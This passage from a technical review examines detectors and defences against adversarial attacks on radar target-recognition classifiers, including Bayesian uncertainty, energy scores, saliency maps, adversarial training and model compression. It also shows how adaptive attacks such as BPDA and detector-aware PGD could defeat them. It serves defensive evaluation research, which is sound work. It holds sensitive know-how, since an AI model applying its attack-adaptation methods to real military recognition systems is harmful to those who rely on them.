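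| Attacked images per 1,000 | False alarms | Attacks caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 330–430 | 87–90% |
| 100 | 90 | 66–86 | 42–49% |
| 10 | 99 | 7–9 | 6–8% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.7–0.9 | under 1% |

Raising the false-alarm rate to 20% catches one or two more of the 10 attacks but doubles the false alarms to 198. If 1% of images are attacked and a detector catches 80% of them, at least half of its alarms will be real only if it flags no more than about 0.8% of clean images. At that rate, a test with 500 clean images would produce about four false alarms, too few to measure the rate reliably.

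A detector with these error rates could still be useful for prioritising checks. An analyst who looks only at the 106 to 108 flagged images out of 1,000 does about a tenth of the work and still sees most of the attacks. Some false alarms would also point to ordinary mistakes. The three networks misclassify 1.6% to 2.9% of clean images, or 16 to 29 out of 990, and uncertainty is likely to be high for some of them. But even if the detector flagged all these mistakes, at least 70 of the 99 false alarms would be correctly classified clean images, which would be lost if all flagged images were rejected automatically.

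### Showing the analyst where to look

For each flagged image, Ye and colleagues also produce a saliency map, which marks the pixels that contributed most to the label. They use guided backpropagation, a method that traces the network's output back to the input and keeps only positive contributions on the way. They repeat this for each draw of the weights, calculate the mean S and standard deviation σ for every pixel, and combine them:

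Ŝ = S/(1 + σ).

The method lowers the score of pixels whose contribution varies a lot from draw to draw, and the map shows only the k pixels with the highest scores. The team reasons that a few scatterers can change the label only if each has a large influence, so they should be among these pixels. The team says the method doesn't work for spread-out attacks such as PGD.

The table shows the share of scatterers that the maps found, in per cent. The ranges cover the three networks:

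| Scatterers added | 10 pixels marked | 50 pixels marked | 100 pixels marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 55–74 | 81–91 | 89–94 |
| Two | 34–51 | 64–78 | 77–86 |
| Three | 24–36 | 55–67 | 69–80 |

A hundred pixels are only 1.3% of an 88 by 88 image, but OTSA's scatterers are always on the vehicle. A tank 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide covers about 600 pixels, so the map can mark a sixth of it. The paper doesn't define what counts as finding a scatterer, and how impressive the results are depends on that definition. If a marked pixel had to coincide with the scatterer's centre, marking 100 random pixels on the tank would find 17% of scatterers. If any of the nine pixels around the centre counted, it would find about 81%. Pixels in a real saliency map are clustered, so this comparison is rough, but the paper could easily have included a random baseline.

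The map also marks 100 pixels when the alarm is false. Any vehicle in a clean image has bright corners and edges that influence its label, and the map would highlight those. An analyst facing 99 false alarms would see 99 maps with apparently suspicious pixels. Testing whether the maps help would require showing analysts flagged images, some attacked and some clean, and counting how often they correctly tell which are which.

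### Unfamiliar images without an attacker

Epistemic uncertainty is meant to rise when an image differs from the training data for any reason. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, found that Bayesian networks were uncertain about attacked images, but similarly uncertain about images with random noise. High uncertainty therefore indicates that an image is unusual but does not show that anyone has tampered with it.

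In radar, clean images can be unusual for many reasons, such as a new viewing angle, different ground or extra equipment on a vehicle. The MSTAR test includes few such cases because its clean images closely resemble the training images. In Shaya's experiments on ATRNet-STAR, accuracy collapsed in new scenes. If the uncertainty score worked as intended, it would be high for many images of such scenes. If half of the clean images exceeded the threshold, a set of 1,000 images containing 10 attacks would produce 495 false alarms.

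An operator could reset the threshold using clean images from the new scene. That would bring the false-alarm rate back down, but the higher threshold would miss more attacks. Retraining on the new scene would be better if labelled images were available.

The score can also be too low. Smith and Gal mapped the uncertainty of a network trained on handwritten digits and found "holes", regions where the network confidently assigned a digit to a meaningless image. They used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network in each run, and suggest that it captures only part of the true posterior. Combining several separately trained networks closed some of the holes. Variational inference also tends to underestimate uncertainty, so Ye and colleagues' networks may have similar holes.

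### Whether the attack was aimed at the detector

OTSA's search does not reward low uncertainty, and Ye and colleagues report no attack that tries to reduce it. They very probably computed the scatterers on the Bayesian networks or on ordinary networks of the same design, since the attack succeeded far more often than scatterers computed on a different network did in the tests by Peng and colleagues.

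The paper doesn't specify whether the search followed the gradient of the averaged prediction or of a single random draw, which could affect detection a good deal. Scatterers tuned to one draw may fool that draw while others still give the correct answer, and the detector measures this disagreement. Scatterers tuned to the average have to fool most draws at once, so they may cause less disagreement and be harder to detect.

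An attacker may lower the uncertainty without trying to. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction, because it equals that entropy minus a quantity that is never negative. Suppose the averaged prediction assigns 99% to a wrong class and spreads the other 1% evenly over the remaining nine. Its entropy is 0.11 bits, so the mutual information is at most 0.11 bits, out of a maximum of 3.3 for ten classes. A very confident wrong answer therefore always has low mutual information. OTSA can stop as soon as confidence in the true class falls below about 10%, when the other 90% may still be split among several classes. Continuing the search until one wrong class dominated might make its images harder to detect.

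Research on photographs gives reason to take this possibility seriously. Smith and Gal tested mutual information as a detector on a network that told cats from dogs. Counting only images that had fooled the network, they reported areas under the curve of 0.67 to 0.73 against two iterative attacks and about 0.49 against a one-step attack. In *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Feng, Rudner and colleagues later found several errors in the code, such as converting the network's scores into probabilities twice and cropping the noisy comparison images wrongly. After they corrected the errors, the detector did no better than chance.

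Feng and colleagues then ran their own tests on small images of digits, clothing and everyday objects. Each test set was half clean and half attacked. They removed the most uncertain images in steps of 1% and averaged the accuracy on those that remained. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, a random one 50% and the worst possible one 12.5%. On CIFAR-10, the set of everyday objects, three kinds of Bayesian network scored between 77% and 85% against the one-step attack but only 20% to 23% against PGD, far below chance. The networks were therefore less uncertain about the images attacked with PGD than about the clean ones, although PGD was designed only to reduce accuracy. *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018) had also reported attacked images that Bayesian networks misclassified with no unusual uncertainty.

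These results come only from optical images, and the detector may work better on radar images. Three scatterers give an attacker much less freedom than PGD, perhaps too little to produce a confident wrong answer on every draw. Zhang and colleagues argue, in their paper on warping, that SAR images contain so little information that effective attacks often need more visible changes than in photographs. Either reason could explain why Ye and colleagues found areas near 0.9, while research on photographs found that detection failed. Another explanation is that OTSA stops too early to be a hard test. Running the same attack for longer would help to decide between these explanations.

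### Other detectors tested on radar images

A simpler detector uses the scores of an ordinary network before it converts them into probabilities. *Energy-Based Adversarial Example Detection for SAR Images* (2022) calculates an energy from the score fᵢ of each class:

E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)).

Converting scores to probabilities keeps only the differences between them. Scores of 10 and 0 give the leading class a probability of 99.995%, and so do scores of 3 and −7. The energies of these two pairs are about −10 and −3, so the energy retains information that the confidence loses. The paper finds that attacked MSTAR images tend to have higher energies than clean ones. A second version of the method also fine-tunes the network to widen this gap.

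The paper tested four pixel attacks on three networks and restricted the changes to smaller and smaller regions, down to the vehicle alone. Two established detectors that examine a network's internal features lost up to nearly 20 points of area under the curve as the region shrank. This loss matters because it is easier to physically change a vehicle than a whole field. The energy detector was less sensitive to the region, but it detected a close relative of PGD effectively only when the changes were restricted to the vehicle, or to the vehicle and its shadow. The paper didn't test added scatterers.

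Wang, Zhang and Chen (2024), in *A Two-Step Adversarial Sample Detection Technique for SAR Image Classification*, begin with a statistic of the image itself. They take the Fourier transform, which splits the image into coarse and fine patterns, and measure how widely the values in the resulting spectrum vary relative to their mean. Images that pass this check go to two classifiers, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. If the classifiers give different labels, the detector flags the image. The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with three earlier detectors, two of which use Bayesian uncertainty. Half of the images were attacked, by PGD, its one-step predecessor or a black-box attack:

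| Detector | MSTAR | Sentinel-1 satellite scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection by attacking the image again | 71–83 | 77–85 |
| Bayesian uncertainty with a density estimate | 72–83 | 72–83 |
| LiBRe (Bayesian) | 80–87 | 79–87 |
| Two-step detector | 96–98 | 98–99 |

On the same scale, the detector by Ye and colleagues would score between 78% and 88% at a false-alarm rate of 10%. Bayesian detectors thus work about equally well against scatterers and pixel changes on MSTAR, at least when the attacker doesn't take the detector into account.

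The two-step detector's higher figures are less reliable. In a detailed count for PGD on one network, it caught 4,926 of 5,172 attacked MSTAR images. That total equals the 3,852 training images plus the 1,320 test images, and the match holds for every vehicle type. Two classifiers usually agree about clean images they were both trained on, so the detector would raise unusually few false alarms if the clean half of the test also included the training images. The published accuracy for this case is 97.82%, but with 246 attacks missed, even a detector with no false alarms would reach only 97.62%. This small difference may come from separate runs.

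The spectral statistic's detection rate also depends heavily on the vehicle. It caught 97% of attacked images of BMP-2s and 99% of those of BTR-70s, but only 30% of those of D7 bulldozers. A single threshold evidently doesn't suit every type. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this step depends on the threshold and want to replace it with a trained classifier.

In *DoFA*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) look for unusual changes in a network's internal features as a scanning block moves across a radar image of a ship. A genetic algorithm chooses the block's size and spacing to balance detection against computing time. According to the abstract, the method had a larger area under the curve than the existing detector under five attacks. The abstract doesn't give the area or a false-alarm rate.

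More recent radar work tends to use detection as part of a larger method. Su and colleagues used an object detector to tune an attack in 2025, and a combined defence for range profiles was published in 2026. Neither result shows how many false alarms a detector would cause in routine use.

### Comparing an image with an altered copy

Another group of detectors classifies an image twice, before and after a mild transformation such as blurring, compression or rotation. The idea is that a genuine vehicle should keep its label, while an attack may stop working. If Z(x) and Z(x′) are the class probabilities for the image and its altered copy, the detector calculates

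D = Σ Z(x) log(Z(x)/Z(x′))

and flags the image when D is large. It needs no retraining and doesn't change the classifier's answers.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*, tested this only on photographs, using three attacks. No single transformation detected all three attacks reliably, so the team trained a small network to combine the scores from nine transformations. This worked significantly better than any one transformation alone.

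The filtering tests by Peng and colleagues give a rough estimate of how well a detector would work on radar images if it compared labels before and after median filtering. The filter undid most of the successful PGD attacks but only about a quarter of the successful attacks with three scatterers. The detector would flag the images whose correct label the filter restored, along with any whose wrong label changed to a different wrong one. It would therefore catch most PGD attacks but probably miss most scatterer attacks. Comparing probabilities instead of labels might catch more of them, but with more false alarms.

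Rotation is a doubtful choice for radar. Although a photograph still looks ordinary after a slight rotation, a large rotation of a SAR image puts the shadow where it never appears in the training images. This could change the classifier's label for a clean vehicle as easily as for an attacked one.

Statistical detectors for photographs have a similar problem. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche, 2021) relies on regularities in how brightness varies from pixel to pixel in natural images. Attacks disturb these regularities. Speckle makes brightness vary differently in radar images, so a radar version would need new statistics. An added scatterer looks much like a genuine echo, so it might not disturb even those statistics much.

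One feature of their system would carry over to radar. The system removes noise only from images that the detector has flagged and sends the rest to the classifier unchanged. A false alarm therefore reduces the quality of an image instead of taking up an analyst's time. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, nine out of ten clean radar images would bypass the filter, so a stronger filter would be acceptable. However, attacked images that the detector missed would bypass it too.

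## Testing defences against an attacker who knows them

Researchers have tested most of the radar filters and detectors described so far only against attacks that did not take them into account. They computed an attack on an unprotected classifier, added the defence and counted how many of the attacked images still caused errors. The attacker in such a test knows the classifier's design and weights but is unaware of the defence, which Kherchouche and colleagues call a grey-box attacker. A white-box attacker also knows the defence.

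A small example shows how misleading a grey-box result can be. Suppose the attacker wants to raise a score that depends on four neighbouring pixels,

s = 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − x₄,

and may change each pixel by up to ε. Raising x₁ and x₃ and lowering x₂ and x₄ increases s by 8ε. A defender now adds a filter that replaces x₁ and x₂ with their average, and does the same with x₃ and x₄. The finished attack disappears, because changes of +ε and −ε average to zero. With the filter in place, however, the score has become x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄, and an attacker who knows this can raise all four pixels and gain 4ε. The filter has only halved what an attacker can achieve, although the grey-box test made it look perfect.

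### Building the defence into the attack

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) sets out most of the standard methods for adaptive attacks and applies them to defences for photographs. When the defence is a filter g in front of a classifier F, the simplest method is to run PGD on the whole chain F(g(x)), so that the gradient measures how each original pixel affects the loss after filtering.

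Computing the attack's gradient through a Gaussian filter smooths the classifier's gradient with the filter's own weights. The speckle-variant attack also smooths its gradient, and it survived Gaussian filtering better than any other attack in the 2022 comparison by Peng and colleagues. PGD run through the filter would get much the same smoothing automatically.

Some filters have no useful gradient. Rounding a pixel to one of 256 levels is an example, because a tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the rounded value as it was. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and PGD has nothing to follow. Athalye and colleagues get round this with the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real filter to obtain the classifier's answer, but replaces the filter with a simpler function when calculating the gradient. If the filtered image resembles the original,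 the simplest choice is to treat the filter as if it did nothing:

∇ₓ L(F(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(F(z), y) at z = g(x).

The attacker filters the current image, calculates the gradient for the filtered version and uses it to change the unfiltered one. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. The real filter has to stay in the forward calculation. When Athalye and colleagues used the simpler function for both the forward calculation and the gradient, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another.

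If the defence includes a random step, such as added noise, the gradient changes from one run to the next. A method called expectation over transformation averages it over n random draws t₁ to tₙ:

(1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(F(tᵢ(x)), y).

The random error in this average is proportional to 1/√n, so 100 draws reduce it to a tenth of the error from a single draw. Xing and colleagues' attack on jamming classifiers already averages over random distortions in this way, but does so to help the attack transfer to unknown networks.

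Filters that work in many steps, such as the diffusion model in *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models* (2023), cause a different problem. A gradient calculated back through the steps can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. For such cases, Athalye and colleagues suggest searching only among images that the filter would leave unchanged. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is a differentiable function chosen so that the filter g gives g(h(z)) = h(z), and searches over z. The attacker then doesn't need to calculate a gradient through the filter.

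BPDA was designed to attack filters that have no gradient, but designers have sometimes counted the lack of a gradient as an advantage. *Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders* (2022), published four years after BPDA, argues that an attacker can't easily attack its filter and classifier together because the filtering method isn't differentiable. It tests the filter against grey-box attackers.

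### Fooling a classifier and a detector together

An attacker who faces a detector has two goals: a wrong label and no alarm. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, write the attack as

maximise L(F(x + δ), y) + L_D(x + δ),

where L_D, the detector's loss, grows as the detector becomes more convinced that the attacked image is clean. The simple sum can lead the search astray. Suppose one candidate image gives the true class a probability of 0.00005 and the detector is 99% sure that it is an attack. Its two losses are 9.9 and 0.01. A second candidate gives the true class 20% and a wrong class 70%, and the detector puts the chance of an attack at 30%. Its losses are 1.6 and 1.2. The sum favours the first candidate by a wide margin, but only the second one succeeds.

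Lapid and colleagues use two variants of PGD that keep the attacker's two goals, fooling the classifier and evading the detector, from working against each other. Selective PGD works only on a goal that is not yet met. It raises the classifier's loss while the label is still correct, and the detector's loss while the alarm is on. Orthogonal PGD removes from each step the part that points along the other goal's gradient, so that a small step towards one goal barely affects the other.

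Their own defence trains the detector on images that fool both networks and leaves the classifier alone. They report that it makes detectors considerably better at recognising adaptive attacks on three collections of photographs. (They call the method RADAR, but the name is an acronym and the data contain no radar.)

### What adaptive attacks did to published defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all of which their developers claimed could withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker. The team's adaptive attacks reduced accuracy to between 0 and 9% for six of these, and to 55% for the seventh. One of the six cleaned each image before classification, as the radar filters do, and its accuracy fell to 0%.

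In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen of the recent defences they chose, although nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test by then. They found that designers often reused an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without working out how to change it for the new one. The team's successful attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. When contacted, all the designers except one group, which did not reply, acknowledged that the attacks worked.

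Tramèr and colleagues make two recommendations that matter for radar defences with several parts. The first is to find the component on which the defence depends, because fooling one or two parts is often enough. The second, for defences that include a detector, is that the attacker can pick a clean image of another class and alter the attacked image until the network's internal features match those of the clean one. A detector that examines these features then has little to detect. Tramèr and colleagues also conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own.

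Certain results suggest that an attack has been badly run against a defence. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- a one-step attack beats an attack with many steps;
- a black-box attack beats a white-box one;
- an attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images;
- random sampling finds successful changes where the gradient search finds none;
- a larger limit doesn't raise the success rate.

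In the warping study by Zhang and colleagues, PGD was stronger than its one-step predecessor against the undefended ResNet, but after JPEG compression PGD succeeded on 46.24% of images and the one-step attack on 61.38%. This reversal suggests that the team probably compressed the images only after the attack had finished. If so, the 46.24% does not show how well JPEG compression would work against an attacker who expected it.

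A test may be unsound even when none of these signs appear. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) note in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient check. They argue that some defences hide their gradients without showing any of the signs.

### Applying the tests to radar defences

A median filter is easy to attack through. Each filtered pixel equals one of the nine pixels in its window, so its gradient is 1 for that pixel and 0 for the other eight. The gradient changes abruptly if a different pixel becomes the median during the attack, but PGD can still use it to find the pixels that determine the filter's output.

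An attacker who knew that a defence used median filtering could adapt the few-pixel version of PGD to it. Median filtering cut this attack's fooling rate to almost nothing because the filter deletes isolated bright pixels, but it would leave most pixels in place if they were grouped in solid blocks. The attack could change 96 pixels in an 88 by 88 image. If the attacker arranged 90 of them in a single 9 by 10 block, a 3 by 3 median filter would remove only the four corners. If the 90 pixels formed ten separate 3 by 3 blocks, each would shrink to a cross of five pixels, leaving 50. Whether such blocks would fool a classifier as often as scattered pixels is unknown.

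Scatterer attacks need even less change. SMGAA already tests thousands of altered versions of each image on the classifier, so the attacker only has to filter each version first. The search could then favour longer scatterers or those whose peaks keep their shape after filtering. The genetic algorithm of Lemeire and colleagues needs no gradient, so it would work even with a filter that isn't differentiable. Given the same effort, an attack that accounts for the filter should do at least as well as one that doesn't, because the attacker could fall back on the scatterers that the ordinary search finds.

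Attacking a learned filter requires a combination of methods. SGCIF-VAE, the radar filter based on a variational autoencoder, consists mostly of differentiable network layers. If it draws its short list of numbers at random for each image, the attacker would average over several draws. The obvious component to target is the step that locates strong scattering points. This step may have no useful gradient, in which case the attacker can use BPDA.

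For the Bayesian detector by Ye and colleagues, the attacker would subtract the uncertainty from the objective:

maximise L(F(x + δ), y) − λ · I(x + δ),

where I is the mutual information, F is the averaged prediction and λ sets the balance. The runs of the network that give the averaged prediction also give the mutual information, so the extra cost is small. Selective PGD would first change the label and then reduce the uncertainty. A fair test would keep the alarm threshold fixed and count the images that are both mislabelled and unflagged. If the published detection rates at 10% false alarms also apply to mislabelled images, three scatterers achieve this against AConvNet on roughly 13% to 31% of images without trying.

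Three scatterers may still leave the attacker too little freedom to meet both goals, which only such a test could settle.

### Adversarial training under direct attack

Adversarial training is a useful baseline because PGD or SMGAA can attack the defended classifier directly. The classifier is an ordinary network with different weights and has no preprocessing step for the attacker to approximate. In the study by Athalye and colleagues, adversarial training with PGD was one of the two defences that didn't depend on making gradients useless to the attacker. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, when attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range.

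Peng and colleagues trained three copies of AConvNet: one normally, one on images with three scatterers and one on PGD. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, with a PGD limit of 4/255:

| Test | Ordinary training | Trained on scatterers | Trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.1 | 97.4 | 96.5 |
| One scatterer | 39.6 | 80.8 | 39.3 |
| Two scatterers | 17.6 | 62.5 | 19.3 |
| Three scatterers | 8.1 | 46.3 | 10.9 |
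| PGD | 41.9 | 13.4 | 86.5 |

Judging by the results, the team computed the attacks on each defended network separately. In their transfer tests, PGD images made for one network hardly ever fooled another, so images made for the ordinary AConvNet could not have reduced the scatterer-trained network to 13.4% accuracy. Scatterers also transfer far too rarely to have reduced the PGD-trained network to 10.9%.

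Training on scatterers thus helped a good deal, at a cost of 0.7 points on clean images. Three scatterers still fooled the network on about 52% of the images it would otherwise have recognised. That is lower than the 62.7% average for median-filtered networks, even though the filter faced only finished attacks. (The comparison is rough, since the 62.7% covers eight networks and a selected set of images.)

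A stronger attack during training might improve the result. To save time, Peng and colleagues used one candidate solution and 20 rounds for each training image, far less than in the full attack. Tramèr and colleagues warn that a network trained on a weak attack won't resist stronger ones. The network trained on scatterers did resist the stronger version to some extent, as well as attacks with one or two scatterers, although it had trained on three.

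Training on PGD examples gave almost no protection against scatterers, because those examples did not include changes of that kind or size. At 4/255, PGD can change each pixel by at most 0.016, and the total change, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, is at most 1.38. Three scatterers change a few dozen pixels by much more than 0.016, and their total change averages 3.58.

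It is harder to explain why training on scatterers made the network weaker against PGD. The network may have learned to rely more on faint detail, which a scatterer leaves unchanged across most of the image. But Peng and colleagues report only one network of each kind, and ordinary networks differ enormously in their resistance to faint changes. Repeating the training with different random starting weights would show whether the drop from 41.9% to 13.4% is typical. The natural next step would be to train a network on both attacks, which they don't report doing.

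Zhang and colleagues' tests of the warping attack support the same conclusion. Training on PGD protected a ResNet about equally well against eight attacks that change pixel values, but less well against warping.

### ARMOR: robustness after compression

Adversarially trained networks are often large, which is a problem on a small satellite. In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe a way to shrink them for a programmable chip without losing their resistance to attack. They train a network on PGD with a limit of 8/255, then remove its internal channels one at a time, preferring those that save the most computation and matter least to the result. After each removal they attack the network again, and stop once its accuracy under attack has fallen by more than 5% of its starting value. Finally, they retrain the network briefly and store most of its numbers with 8 bits instead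 of 32.

The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after compression. The team used five classes from FUSAR-Ship, a set of radar images of ships.

| Network | MSTAR, no attack | MSTAR, PGD | FUSAR-Ship, no attack | FUSAR-Ship, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 97.57 → 97.48 | 75.71 → 73.77 | 54.52 → 52.75 | 42.36 → 40.74 |
| AlexNet | 92.29 → 92.41 | 75.42 → 73.11 | 44.96 → 44.56 | 39.04 → 38.99 |
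| Two-Stream | 94.76 → 94.06 | 83.79 → 82.47 | 52.05 → 51.40 | 41.81 → 41.29 |

Compression made AlexNet 18 times smaller on MSTAR and lowered its accuracy under attack by 2.3 points. There is little sign that rounding to 8 bits produced a false improvement by spoiling the attacker's gradient, as it could in principle. Rounding alone lowered accuracy under PGD by 0.4 to 0.7 points on MSTAR and never raised it by more than 0.3 points on the ships.

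These figures measure accuracy under one attack, PGD, which is how Wickramasinghe and colleagues define robustness. Their test attack differs from the training attack only in running 20 steps instead of 10. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 steps, as many as each attack needed to stop improving, so a longer attack might lower the accuracies further. Peng and colleagues' results also give good reason to doubt that the networks would resist attacks using scatterers.

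The team mentions severe class imbalance in the ship data, which makes those results harder to interpret. A network that gave every ship the most common label would be immune to any attack, so AlexNet's loss of only six points under PGD could partly reflect a tendency to favour that label.

### What the attacker knew in each radar test

The table lists the radar defences described so far. A brief search in October 2026 found no test of a radar filter or detector in which the attacker built the whole defence into the attack. Such tests may exist, but they are not routine in this field.

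| Defence | Study | What the attacker knew | Did the attack take the defence into account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, simple filters, resizing | Peng and colleagues | The classifier | No, the team treated finished attacks |
| SGCIF-VAE (learned filter) | 2026 paper on class-irrelevant filtering | Unclear | None found |
| Diffusion equation | 2026 paper on nondivergence diffusion | Unclear | None found |
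| JPEG compression | Zhang and colleagues | The classifier | Probably not |
| Randomised smoothing | Zhang and colleagues | The classifier | Unclear |
| Bayesian uncertainty | Ye and colleagues | The classifier, very probably with its random weights | No, the attack ignored the uncertainty |
| Energy score | 2022 paper on energy-based detection | The classifier | None found |
| Two-step detector | Wang, Zhang and Chen | The classifier, or only its answers | None found |
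| DoFA (feature changes in ship images) | Zhang, Zeng and colleagues | Unclear | None found |
| Six "defense strategies" | Su and colleagues | Substitute networks and a detector's responses | Partly |
| Combined defence for range profiles | Shen and colleagues | The classifier or a substitute | None found |
| Cadence-velocity diagram | Czerkawski and colleagues | The network that reads the diagram | Only if PGD started from the Doppler-time map, which is unclear |
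| Adversarial training | Peng and colleagues | The defended network | Yes |
| Adversarial training | Czerkawski and colleagues | The defended network | Yes |
| Adversarial training with compression | Wickramasinghe and colleagues | The defended network | Yes |

Su and colleagues come closest to an adaptive attack on a detector, because they used an object detector's responses to set the strength of their change. They didn't use the responses to choose its pattern, though, and an attacker who also shaped the pattern to avoid detection could probably make a stronger change without being detected.

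### How much a real attacker would know

Some researchers would object that the attacker assumed in a white-box test hardly exists. Ye and colleagues call pixel attacks hardly feasible in practice. Zhang and colleagues say attacking the real classifier directly is difficult, and that building the attack on a substitute network is more practical. On this view, a filter is adequate if it stops a finished attack, since a real attacker would know neither the filter nor the network behind it.

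Researchers don't follow this reasoning consistently. Zhang and colleagues' main results are all white-box. The paper on the Bayesian detector dismisses PGD as impractical. Two of *ARMOR*'s four authors also worked on that detector, yet *ARMOR* measures robustness with PGD alone.

The objection also mixes limits on what an attacker can do with limits on what they know. An attacker who can only place reflectors near a vehicle has little control over the image, but may still know exactly how the classifier and its filter work. Physical limits are therefore a good reason to restrict a test to scatterers that could exist, but not to hide the defence from the attacker. Peng and colleagues' test of scatterer training already combines simulated scatterers with full knowledge of the defended network, and a median filter could be tested the same way.

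Secrecy may also protect simple defences only weakly. An attacker who suspects a filter but doesn't know which one could average the gradient over several likely filters, as they could over the possible outcomes of a random step. A defence that works only while it stays secret could also fail without warning, because its details can leak without the operator finding out.

Transfer tests, the best measure of how much an attacker is hindered by not knowing the target network, partly support the objection. Three scatterers designed for one network fooled another on only about a quarter of images on average, even though both networks were trained on the same MSTAR data, which a real attacker might not have. The rate varies widely, however. Lemeire and colleagues' reflectors, computed on AConvNet, fooled AlexNet on more than three quarters of images.

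Those transfer tests used undefended victims, so they can't show how a filter or a detector would perform against an attacker with a substitute network. Multiplying the transfer rate by the rate of surviving a filter would estimate this for a filter only if the two properties were unrelated. For scatterer attacks, a quarter of which transfer and about seven in ten of which survive a median filter, the estimate would be 18%. Other attacks show no simple pattern. The few-pixel version of PGD had the highest average transfer rate in Peng and colleagues' comparison, 44.3%, but almost never survived the median filter, while the speckle-variant attack did well on both measures.

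A defence can also fail against an attacker who lacks white-box access. Kherchouche and colleagues mention an early defence that passed photographs through a stack of denoising networks. In a black-box test, an attack computed on another model got past it. Researchers could test radar filters for the same weakness by having the attacker compute the scatterers using a substitute classifier with a range of plausible filters in front of it. They could then try those scatterers on a different network with a filter that the attacker had not included.
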